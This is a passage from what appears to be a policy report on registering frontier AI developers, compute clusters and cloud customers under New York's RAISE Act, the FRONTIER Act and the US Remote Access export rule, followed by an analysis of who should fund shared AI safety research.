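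According to the National Law Review guide, a developer sets up access to the portal, confirms that the person filing may act for it, and submits the statement. The department has also set dates for a separate filing, the summary of catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its own models. This is due within 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, unless the office agrees to another schedule in writing. A summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April. It is less clear whether the office expects one in January for the last quarter of 2026, before the law took effect, and the guide tells companies to confirm which period applies.

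These quarterly summaries may be more useful than the registration. A company can fill in the statement without saying anything about its models, but in the summary it has to describe the risks of systems the public may not know exist.

Neither Infobae nor the compliance guide mentions a formal regulation, a question about hardware or the size of the first assessment, so for now the form appears to follow the statute's list.

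### A federal registry in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create a national version of New York's list. As introduced, the bill's registration section is nearly a copy of New York's. Developers would file the same names, offices, owners and contacts with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, pay a fee that covers the cost of the registry, and renew every year instead of every two.

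The bill differs more in whom it covers. It sorts developers into tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tier below. It measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including that of affiliates.

| Tier | Test, for developers with a run above 10²⁶ operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | none beyond the run | publish a report on each new model, report safety incidents |
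| Large | revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | register, publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | hire a licensed outside verifier |

The $4.5 billion that the company in the example spends on chips would probably count towards the $1 billion threshold, because the bill includes capitalised spending if it relates to AI development. But the company must also have more than $50 million in revenue, so a start-up with no sales would not have to register, as in New York. Revenue of $17 million a year for three years would be enough to require registration under the bill, compared with $500 million in a single year under New York's law.

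Once the registry was running, a developer would have 90 days to file after it first qualified as large. If the example company qualified on the day it began a run of 10²⁶ operations, the run would end 71 days before the statement was due. As with New York's statement, officials would learn who the developers are but get little help with timing. The Under Secretary could raise the tiers' thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If more efficient training allowed capable models to be built with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring their developers back into the registry.

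The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Because the listed subjects do not include registration, New York could argue that its disclosure statement and its assessment survive, but developers could reply that a disclosure statement is a form of transparency. States and developers could also dispute whether the limit on "new" obligations applies to laws that states passed before the bill.

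Representative Trahan was reworking the text in November 2026. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only less stringent state laws. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not endorsed the new version. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, so she may not need his support to get a bill through the House. It would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto to become law.

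Under the revised version, courts would have to decide what "less stringent" means for a register. If they compared the laws provision by provision, New York's statement might no longer be required, since it allows two years between renewals and has the higher revenue threshold. The result would be much harder to predict if they compared the laws as a whole.

### Yearly reports from data centres

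H.R. 9183, Representative Nanette Barragán's bill, would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts. Each report would cover a particular site, so although the bill is unrelated to AI safety, it would produce something closer to a cluster register than New York's law does.

The reports would come late for safety purposes. Suppose a site with 57,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what 50 megawatts supports, opened in January and first reported after the end of the year. By then its tenants could have completed seven consecutive training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. The reports would also go to the Environmental Protection Agency, which has no role in AI safety. An operator that only rents out space could fill out a report without knowing what its tenants train.

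Congress could fix part of this by adding just two questions to the report, on who owns the chips and on their total processing performance, and letting the agency pass the answers to the Commerce Department. Environmental groups might not welcome this, since it would give data centre companies a national security argument for keeping the whole report secret.

### Companies, models and clusters

| Regime | Status in late 2026 | What it registers | Who files | First filing |
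|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order and 2024 proposal | revoked, never final | models and clusters | developers, and whoever acquires or possesses a cluster | quarterly, with plans for the next six months |
| EU AI Act | in force | models | developers | within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that a model will |
| New York's RAISE Act | in force from 1 January 2027 | companies | large developers | before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state |
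| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | bill | companies | large developers | a year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if later |
| H.R. 9183 | bill | sites | operators | yearly |

No US law now in force seems to require domestic AI clusters to be registered as such. The three state laws on frontier AI regulate developers. California requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days, and Illinois adds independent audits, as The Paypers reports. The 2023 order required the federal government to collect reports on clusters, but it was revoked after 15 months. Utilities and permitting offices hold some of the same information, such as requests for grid connections and applications for backup generators, but they collect it for other purposes and often under the name of a subsidiary. A state law on energy or water use may also require reports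 from large data centres, though these might not cover chips.

A legislature that wanted a cluster register would therefore have to design most of the form itself. The owner could file when it orders the chips, giving the intended site, the chip models and their number. Filing before then would fill the register with projects that never get built, while filing later would leave the authority little time to ask questions. When the machines start work, the operator would confirm the address, the installed capacity, the power supply and any fast links to other sites. It would also name someone who can be reached at any hour and has the authority to shut the machines down. The owner and operator would both update the file when capacity changed by, say, a tenth, or when the site changed hands.

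Before each large run, the developer would file a separate notice giving the planned number of operations, the sites and the start date. After the run, it would report the actual number of operations. If the example cluster hosted one large run in its first year, there would be four short filings in all, and each additional run would add two. The leasing company would not have to learn what its customer was training, and the developer would not have to vouch for a building it doesn't control.

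### What to publish and what to keep secret

There is a strong case for publishing at least the names of registrants, because rivals, journalists and former employees could then notice who is missing, at no cost to the authority. New York and the FRONTIER Act both provide for a public list that leaves out contact details. Leaving them out seems right, because someone who knew whom an official would call to stop a training run could impersonate the official.

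The 2024 proposal would have kept companies' filings secret, because the Defense Production Act barred BIS from publishing them unless the president found that withholding them was contrary to national defence. The public might never have learned which companies had filed, let alone which had failed to. However, companies could have been franker than they would be in a public document.

Secrecy also limits other researchers, even those who work for the state. New York's new testing centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. It will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, which developers must publish anyway. The centre would learn far more about unreleased models if it could see the confidential quarterly summaries.

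The statute, as published by the New York State Senate, exempts those summaries and reports of safety incidents from requests under the state's freedom of information law, but the exemption does not mention the disclosure statements. A reporter could therefore request a private developer's list of owners, and the department would have to decide whether a general exemption, such as the one for trade secrets, applies.

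Descriptions of developers' security would be more useful to spies than the location and rough size of a very large cluster. Those facts are hard to hide, and Epoch AI has already published an estimate for Meta's site, so registering them would help a foreign intelligence service only a little. But the 2024 questions would also have asked every developer how it protected its weights, both physically and against hackers. One office would then have held descriptions of the defences of up to 15 companies, and a thief who obtained them could have targeted the company with the weakest.

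BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, yet its draft had companies announce their plans by email. In 2023, hackers linked to China had broken into the email account of the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS. A rival government, or someone trading in the company's shares, would have reason to steal even a short notice that a company will start a very large run within six months.

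New York and the FRONTIER Act both let developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. In New York, the developer keeps the full version for five years, according to DWT. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the developer would also have to send the full version to the Under Secretary. Officials could then more easily check whether a redaction was justified, but an intruder could steal more from the government because it would hold every large developer's secrets in one place. The bill directs the Under Secretary to limit access to incident and risk reports to staff who need them, but as drafted, this limit does not cover the unredacted copies.

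The same bill's rules for auditors are a better model. A developer must show its auditor everything relevant, but may insist that the auditor read it on the premises and may restrict notes and copies. A cluster register could treat security plans the same way. The company would certify that it had a plan, and a vetted inspector would read it on site. The authority would be unable to compare companies' plans without visiting them, which is a real drawback when it has few staff.

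The confidential file could hold the exact location and capacity, and the public list could give a vaguer version. For the example cluster, the public entry might name the three companies and the state, and give the capacity as "more than 100,000 H100-equivalents". Officials would hold the street address and the figure of 150,000. Planned runs are more sensitive than completed ones, so the authority could wait until each year ended and then publish the number of large runs without naming the developers. But with only five to ten companies on the register, informed readers would often guess which company a figure described.

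## Registering customers who rent computing power

A register of chip owners often doesn't show who is using the chips. Suppose a developer rents 7,900 H100s for a year, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and splits the order evenly among four cloud companies. At $2 an hour per chip, each company sees a customer with about 2,000 chips and a yearly bill of $35 million. The register could list all four sites correctly and still have no record of the training run, unless the developer reported it. The developer could also go through a reseller, which rents capacity in bulk and rents it out to others. The cloud company would then know only the reseller.

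Export officials have had trouble for years identifying who uses computing power that another company owns. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the January 2025 export rule, one speaker thought some of the capacity attributed to Microsoft and Oracle was probably for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other clients. A register of owners would have listed Microsoft and Oracle but not their clients.

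A government can close this gap by requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers and report them. Banks call this duty know-your-customer checks, or KYC.

### What a cloud provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued for using cloud providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. They said authorities relied too heavily on what developers reported about themselves, some of which providers could check. Providers would secure customers' models against theft, keep records of computing use, verify who customers were and what they ran, and in some cases cut off those who broke the rules.

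A provider already collects much of the necessary information in order to send its bills.

| What the provider has | What it can work out | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| chips reserved and hours used | the most operations the customer could have performed | what the customer used elsewhere |
| traffic between the chips | whether they are probably working on one job | what the job is for |
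| invoices and payments | who pays | who benefits |
| ownership documents | the declared owners | whether someone else is in control |

For example, without opening a customer's files, the provider can calculate that 400 H100s running for 30 days can perform at most about 10²⁴ operations, and about 4 × 10²³ at 40% of peak.

According to Heim and colleagues, providers could probably also tell large-scale training from inference. But they could not determine what data a customer trained on, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. This matters for rules such as the 2023 order's lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, because a provider that saw only chips and traffic could not tell such a model from a chatbot. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which would let customers prove such facts without revealing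 the underlying data, can eventually help, but it needs more research.

Telling training from inference may also have become harder since 2024, because the attempts that a model generates in reinforcement learning look much like inference. The paper listed evasion as an unsolved problem. There is still little evidence that such monitoring works, or that training can be recognised from a site's power use.

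Provider and customer are also not always separate among the leading developers, some of which own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a cloud company. Heim and colleagues would therefore treat a company's internal use like a customer's. But a company that reports on itself is a weaker check than an independent supplier, and so is a cloud company that has invested in its largest customer.

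The 2023 order was to start by requiring identity checks on foreign customers and reports when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record keeping to domestic customers at the frontier. After President Trump revoked the order, the idea reappeared in export controls, which aim to keep computing power from particular countries.

### The Remote Access rule

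In October 2023, US rules began restricting exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, even if the chips went to a third country. The rules did not clearly cover renting computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, as data centres there served Chinese customers.

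Under the US export rule of November 2026, or Remote Access rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. The threshold applies to the combined computing power these customers receive, at one data centre or across linked ones.

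"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. It must obtain details of the data centre's customer checks, including whether people or companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier must presume that it needs a licence unless it can resolve the doubt.

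This presumption may be the most useful part of the rule for anyone designing a register. A data centre operator that does not answer may lose its supply of new chips, which is a much greater threat than New York's penalty of $1,000 a day. The threat is weaker for an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

The checks also have to reach beyond the data centre's direct customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A data centre can ask a French start-up who its owners are, but it will find it much harder to learn who buys the start-up's models.

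If a data centre starts serving listed companies above the threshold after the sale, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the owner or operator needs a licence. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips and to data centres run by US companies. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must also warn recipients about the restriction (National Law Review, 2026).

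Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to listed companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. That gives them until 17 February 2027, counting from 19 November 2026, when the rule took effect. BIS will decide applications case by case.

The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Applying the exemption requires knowing what software the customer runs, which is the hardest thing for a provider to see. A customer could rent chips for recommendations and train a language model on them at night. The provider might notice a change in traffic, but it would probably have to rely on the customer's word or ask to inspect the customer's code.

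As a customer register, the rule has two large gaps. It applies only to data centres outside the United States, according to National Law Review, so it gives officials no list of who rents chips in Virginia or Texas. It also depends on nationality, so a company with no links to a listed country can rent 100,000 H100s abroad without anyone having to report what it plans to train. The rule's separate reporting duty for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, comes closer to a register. Suppliers that use the exemption for US-owned recipients there must tell BIS each month which chips they sent, how many, to whom and who the ultimate parents are. But the reports do not record later rentals of those chips.

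### The dispute over legal authority

BIS controls exports of goods, software and technology. It advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, because the provider sends none of these to the user, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud services but did not become law. WilmerHale says this history suggests that BIS itself thought it needed new powers, and finds it unclear whether the agency has authority for every part of the new rule.

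BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls". It could argue that it is still regulating hardware, by setting conditions on how people use American chips after export. That argument looks fairly strong when a supplier is about to ship chips to a data centre whose customers it knows. It is weaker when a foreign operator that has owned its chips for years signs a new customer, because no chips are being shipped and the operator may never have agreed to any conditions.

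The 90-day deadline is also legally unclear. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would exempt a data centre from, and does not specifically define "significant" computing power for this purpose, though BIS appears to mean the 12 million threshold. The stated consequence of having no licence is "future export restrictions". This threat to cut off supply may be effective even if the legal duty is doubtful.

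BIS also says that its 2023 restriction has always covered some rentals. It interprets chips as being "for" a Chinese company if that company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. It says companies that broke this rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and operators who relied on the older advice have good reason to object.

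Nvidia appears to have adopted a similar policy. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that the company told data centre operators in November 2026 that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Meeting this condition would not satisfy the new rule. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could meet Nvidia's condition while renting 4,900 to Chinese customers, more than six times the number that triggers the licence requirement.

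A legislature that wanted domestic customer checks could avoid most of this dispute by requiring them by statute. It would then regulate the service explicitly, without having to treat a new rental contract as a transfer of chips.

### A customer with 400 chips in each of two places

Suppose a company with a Chinese parent rents 400 H100s from each of two linked data centres in Malaysia. National Law Review puts the TPP of an H100 at 15,832, so each data centre provides about 6.33 million TPP, just over half the threshold. Together they provide about 12.67 million, so the rule applies if the suppliers or operators have the necessary knowledge. If the customer gave up 43 chips, it would fall below the threshold.

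If one company runs both data centres, it can see both contracts and add them up. If different companies run them, each sees an order for 400 chips, a yearly bill of about $7 million and perhaps heavy traffic to an outside address. Each can learn about the Chinese parent by asking, but neither can see the other's contract unless they share records. A server maker that supplies both might be the only company able to link the two contracts, because it has to collect customer information from each operator.

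If the chips were already installed, the second contract would take the total over the threshold. But the second operator might not know about the first contract. The definition describes facilities whose networks let them work "as a unified whole", so it is also unclear whether the data centres would count as linked if only the customer's own software connected them.

Small changes to the facts would change the result. If the data centres were not linked, neither would reach 12 million TPP through this customer alone. But if one of them held only 700 H100s in total, the customer would be using 57% of its computing power, and BIS could apply its reading of the 2023 restriction. If another Chinese company already rented 400 H100s at one of the data centres, that site would exceed the new threshold by itself. If the customer were French and worked only for French clients, its rentals would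 not count towards the threshold, however many chips it rented. Suppliers would still need the rule's separate licence to send new chips to Malaysia, unless the recipient was a US company or had a US parent.

How much these 800 chips matter for AI safety depends on what the customer trains. They are far too few for a frontier run, but at 40% of peak speed they would take less than four days to pass the 2023 order's threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models.

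### What banking can teach

Banks have to identify their customers, find out who owns any that are companies, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Heim and colleagues cite these rules as a precedent, along with airlines' duty to check passengers' identities and phone companies' duty to retain records.

The precedent from finance is only partly encouraging. American financial firms send the Treasury more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, far more than investigators can follow up, and staff spend much of their time checking ordinary customers. Large failures still occur. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion from non-resident customers, many of them shell companies, passed through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions by value outside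 automated monitoring. Both banks had rules requiring customer checks, but they also earned money from customers they should have questioned.

Cloud companies would have the same conflict of interest, perhaps a stronger one. A tenant with 20,000 H100s pays about $350 million a year at $2 per GPU-hour, and a mid-sized provider may have few other tenants that large. An authority should therefore inspect some of the checks itself and not just collect certificates.

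Identity checks, ownership checks and record keeping carry over well from banking, as does the rule against splitting transactions. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report. A customer register would need a similar offence for developers that divide a rental among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold.

Suspicious activity reports would not work well for computing providers, because banks have decades of experience with patterns that suggest money laundering and nobody has a comparable list for dangerous AI training. A fixed threshold would be easier to apply. Each provider could report any customer with more than 800 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year requires, and name the customer's ultimate parent. The authority would add up the reports. A developer could then assemble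 7,900 H100s undetected only by splitting them among at least ten providers and escaping notice at every one. A customer with 400 chips in each of two places would stay out of the register, which seems acceptable for finding frontier training but not for finding biological models.

### Privacy, small providers and lost business

Customers may fear that their cloud company will read their code. A register does not require this, since records of chips, hours and ownership are enough to identify a large user. The fear is more reasonable if providers must also verify what customers run, as Heim and colleagues propose, or check who qualifies for an exemption such as the one for recommender systems. It is therefore best to keep registration separate from inspection. If a report raised a concern, the authority could question the customer directly, so that a cloud company that also builds AI models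 would not have to examine a rival's work.

A domestic register would burden small providers less than the Remote Access rule. Under that export rule, even the operator of a foreign data centre with 300 H100s may have to answer detailed questions, because the data centre could be linked to others. With a reporting threshold of 800 H100s, a provider that size would never have a customer to report, though it might occasionally have to confirm that it was not part of a larger system. A customer just above the threshold would pay its provider about $14 million a year. An ownership check costing $50,000, a generous estimate, would be less than half a per cent of that. Heim and colleagues similarly expected their scheme to have little effect on competition, because it covers only providers with large AI infrastructure and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

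The worry about lost business is harder to dismiss. SIA (2025), the trade association of the American chip industry, said that the January 2025 export rule was "poorly calibrated" and risked undermining US leadership. It also complained that the government had not formally consulted the industry. Companies could make a similar complaint about the Remote Access rule, which took effect before the comment period closed. However, the 2025 rule would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, so SIA's objection is weak evidence of what customers would do if they only had to prove who they were.

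Some customers would probably leave American providers. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could make it harder for these providers to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments, and that their scheme depends on other countries adopting it too. A foreign ministry might reasonably object to having its computing use reported to the US government. The US could reduce this problem by letting the ministry report to its own government instead, if that government ran a comparable register. Companies with nothing to hide would have less reason to move, since they already give their banks much of the same information.

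## Deciding what a shared safety budget pays for

An authority has to decide what the money is for before it can work out what to charge registrants. The money could pay for the supervisor's running costs, independent evaluation of models, published safety research, the search for unregistered clusters, or compensation after accidents. Free-riding is a problem only for services that benefit companies even if they don't pay. The authority can bill the companies that use the other services.

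### Five uses for the money

Particular companies cause most supervision costs. If officials spend 300 hours checking one developer's filings, that developer caused the expense, and a company outside the register benefits little. The main exception is the cost of setting up the office, because later entrants also benefit from having it.

Only some of the benefits of evaluation are shared. Testing a model mainly helps its developer and that developer's customers, but any developer can copy the testing method once it is public. Some free-riding already happens between countries. British taxpayers fund the country's AI Security Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both listed vulnerabilities that it found in their models, but none found by its American counterpart, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Another reason to pay for evaluation jointly is that testers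 may be lenient with developers that hire them.

Free-riding is clearest with published research. If a team publishes a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, developers that contributed nothing can use it too. The authority could share results only with developers that pay, but those that refused would then run less safe models, and the public would bear much of the risk.

Searching for unregistered clusters harms the companies whose clusters it finds and helps nearly everyone else. Registrants gain because their rivals have to pay too. But no single registrant would want to fund a search that helps all its competitors equally, so it makes sense to share the cost.

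A compensation fund that covers only companies that have paid could still face free-riding, because the victims of a developer outside the fund would need help too. If the fund paid them, rivals would be covering that developer's accident. CSIS finds that current US frontier bills set the damage threshold for catastrophic risk at more than $1 billion. A single accident of that size would use up two years of a $500 million annual budget. Compensation therefore needs a separate pool, like those nuclear operators have, because one accident could otherwise end the research programme.

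### The free-rider model

A simple model shows why developers may fail to fund work that would benefit them all. Suppose there are N developers, and each dollar of shared safety work is worth b dollars to every one of them, whether or not it paid:

gain to a developer = b × total paid by all developers − its own payment

When a developer pays one more dollar, each of the N developers, including the one that paid, gets b dollars of benefit. A developer therefore pays voluntarily only if b is at least 1, while the group gains whenever Nb is more than 1. If b is below 1 and Nb is above 1, every developer would be better off if they all paid, but none has a reason to pay voluntarily.

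Suppose there are five developers and b is 0.4, an invented figure because nobody has measured b. A developer that pays $1 gets back $0.40 and so loses $0.60, but the five together get $2.00. If each paid $100 million into a $500 million budget, each would receive $200 million in benefits and come out $100 million ahead.

Now a sixth developer enters the market and pays nothing. It still receives $200 million in benefits. If it paid its $100 million share, the budget would grow to $600 million and its benefits to $240 million, but its net gain would fall to $140 million.

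| Developers paying, out of six | Budget | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | – | $0 |
| 1 | $100m | −$60m | $40m |
| 2 | $200m | −$20m | $80m |
| 3 | $300m | $20m | $120m |
| 4 | $400m | $60m | $160m |
| 5 | $500m | $100m | $200m |
| 6 | $600m | $140m | – |

Whatever the others do, paying leaves a developer $60 million worse off than not paying. If five developers pay and the sixth does not, the sixth takes nothing directly from them, because it does not use up the research. But the other five may follow its example, and if they all do, the budget falls to zero and each loses its $100 million gain.

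### Where the model falls short

Some of the value of safety work goes only to the company that pays for it, though the model assumes that the payer benefits no more than its rivals. If a dollar spent on safety also made the payer's own product more reliable, and this was worth another $0.70 to the payer, its return would rise from $0.40 to $1.10 and it would spend the money without being forced to. This helps explain why developers employ safety teams. It also suggests that a shared budget should avoid work that helps sell products, because companies will probably do that work anyway.

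Reputation is another private benefit, but it probably depends more on whether a company gives than on how much. A company that gives $50 million is unlikely to earn ten times as much goodwill as one that gives $5 million. Reputation can therefore explain small gifts better than large ones.

Competition makes free-riding worse. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author in which each developer splits its spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes. A company that pays for safety therefore loses ground to those that don't. If this cost the company another $0.30 for each dollar it spent, its loss in the example would rise from $0.60 to $0.90. Charging every developer would remove much of the extra loss, because their relative positions would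 change little. But developers would still lose ground to any foreign rival that did not have to pay the charge.

Developers could also agree to pay only if others do. In the table, payers gain only when there are at least three of them. If three developers sign an agreement that ends when any of them leaves, each gains $20 million by staying and nothing by leaving. The threat to end the agreement is credible because the remaining two would lose money by continuing to pay. A fourth developer would have no reason to join, since its gain would fall from $120 million to $60 million. Such an agreement could sustain a budget of $300 million, with half the developers free-riding.

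An agreement among all six that ended if anyone refused would be worth $140 million to each. But if one refused, the other five would still gain $100 million each by going ahead, so one might refuse, reasonably expecting the others to go ahead without it. A legal duty to pay solves this problem if the authority can enforce it.

The most important omission is the benefit to the public, because b counts only what developers gain. In *Racing to Safety*, the law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel argue that AI companies capture the rewards of powerful systems while society bears the gravest risks. As a result, they write, spending on capabilities exceeds spending on safety by a factor in the tens or even the hundreds. If b were only 0.1, five developers would together get back $0.50 for each dollar, so they would be right, as a group, not to spend it, even though the same dollar might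 be worth $3 to everyone else. No agreement among developers, however well designed, would fund that work. For a company whose product the research shows to be dangerous, b could even be negative.

### What developers give voluntarily

The main shared fund that developers have created is small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The money came from those four companies and several philanthropic donors, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Even if the companies had contributed $10 million in equal shares, with nothing from the donors, each would have paid $2.5 million, about the price of 83 H100s. The fund has made two rounds of grants and will spend what remains on narrow, urgent projects. It received more than 100 proposals for the grants it announced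 in December 2025, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

A larger sum has gone to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute set up for research into making AI systems act as their developers intend. In February 2026 the fund reached £27 million (about $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, and public bodies in Canada and Australia also support it.

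Other pledges in 2026 look much bigger, but little of the money is clearly for this kind of research. In March the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, promised $1 billion in grants over the following year. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) describes the main purposes as health research and reducing AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. In November OpenAI committed $2 million to research on AI and children, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*.

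OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered a new British laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats. Credits cost a company less than their face value if it has spare capacity, and the laboratory cannot use them to pay salaries.

These sums are consistent with the free-rider model but don't prove it. The companies may doubt that outside research is worth much, or may prefer to spend the money on their own safety teams, whose budgets aren't included in these figures. The gifts show that developers will pay something towards work their rivals can use. However, voluntary commitments can be short-lived. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) notes that OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" safety research team less than a year after creating it.

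### What governments spend

Public institutes have more money than the voluntary funds, at least in Britain. DSIT, the UK's science department, gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't give the number of years. If the institute spreads the extra money evenly over the four years to 2029/30, its budget will be £90 million a year, or about $120 million.

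The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, as it did in each of the two previous years. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would double this to $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say exactly what the centre needed. The Senate's 2027 spending plan gives the centre's parent agency $1.1 billion, but the summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* has no separate figure for the centre.

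Estimates of the funding gap between the two institutes differ. Transformer wrote in mid-2026 that the British one had almost six times as much, while AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the ratio at about eight in November. AP's ratio matches the planned £60 million converted to dollars at the exchange rate used for OpenAI's gift. Adding the extra British money, spread over four years, would raise the ratio to about twelve.

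| Fund or institute | Latest figure | Who pays | Who decides how to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | just over $10 million since 2023 | four developers and philanthropic donors | the developers' industry body |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | governments, companies and charities | the UK institute, with outside experts |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year, plus £120 million | British taxpayers | the UK government |
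| CAISI | $10 million a year | US taxpayers | the US Commerce Department |

Registrants could easily afford to close the American gap. If they split the cost of a $100 million-a-year centre in proportion to their capacity, the company with 150,000 H100s and a 3% share would owe $3 million a year, the price of 100 of its chips.

### Proposals to set money aside for safety

The oldest well-known proposal would leave the money with the developers. In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A company with a $3 billion research budget would have to spend at least $1 billion, far more than any levy under discussion would charge it. But the company would choose the projects itself, could keep the results secret, and would have a strong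 incentive to label ordinary product testing as safety work. The rule would therefore increase spending but might not increase the amount of safety research that developers share.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a 25% tax credit for spending on AI security research and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year and publish its findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). In the free-rider model, the credit cuts the cost of a dollar of research to $0.75. With b at 0.4, the developer needs another $0.35 in private value before it will pay, compared with $0.60 without the credit. Companies would therefore do some research that was already nearly worthwhile to them, but the credit would not fund research whose benefits are almost entirely shared.

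The credit could also be expensive. If it applied to all of a company's qualifying spending, a developer that raised its budget from $100 million to $101 million would collect $25 million for $1 million of additional research. Applying it only to the increase would avoid this. Taxpayers would bear the cost either way, which may make the proposal easier to pass. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that tax credits and government purchasing can get around the industry's organised resistance to mandates.

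Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would combine a credit for safety research with incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products, and would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) summarises an earlier version, which would have funded that work from penalties for non-compliance. Both versions make careless companies pay the most, which seems fair. But they are a poor way to fund research that takes several years, because the income falls as developers behave better, and could fall to zero.

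Most other proposals to tax AI have different aims. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend studying surcharges on the use of models as a response to AI's economic risks, such as lost tax revenue as machines replace workers. LPE Project's *What a tax on AI can teach the left* describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a tax on AI companies' shares, which would finance a fund that makes payments to the public. Safety research would have to compete with these causes for the same money, and payments to voters are likely to be more popular.

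No law in force appears to fund safety research from charges on AI developers or clusters. CSIS finds that the main state and international frameworks share four duties, which all concern the developer's own models. Developers must adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. New York comes closest to a levy, but its assessment covers only the cost of administering the RAISE Act. The state could perhaps argue that administration includes checking whether a developer's safety framework works as described, but it would be much harder to justify university research grants as administration.

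### Who controls the fund

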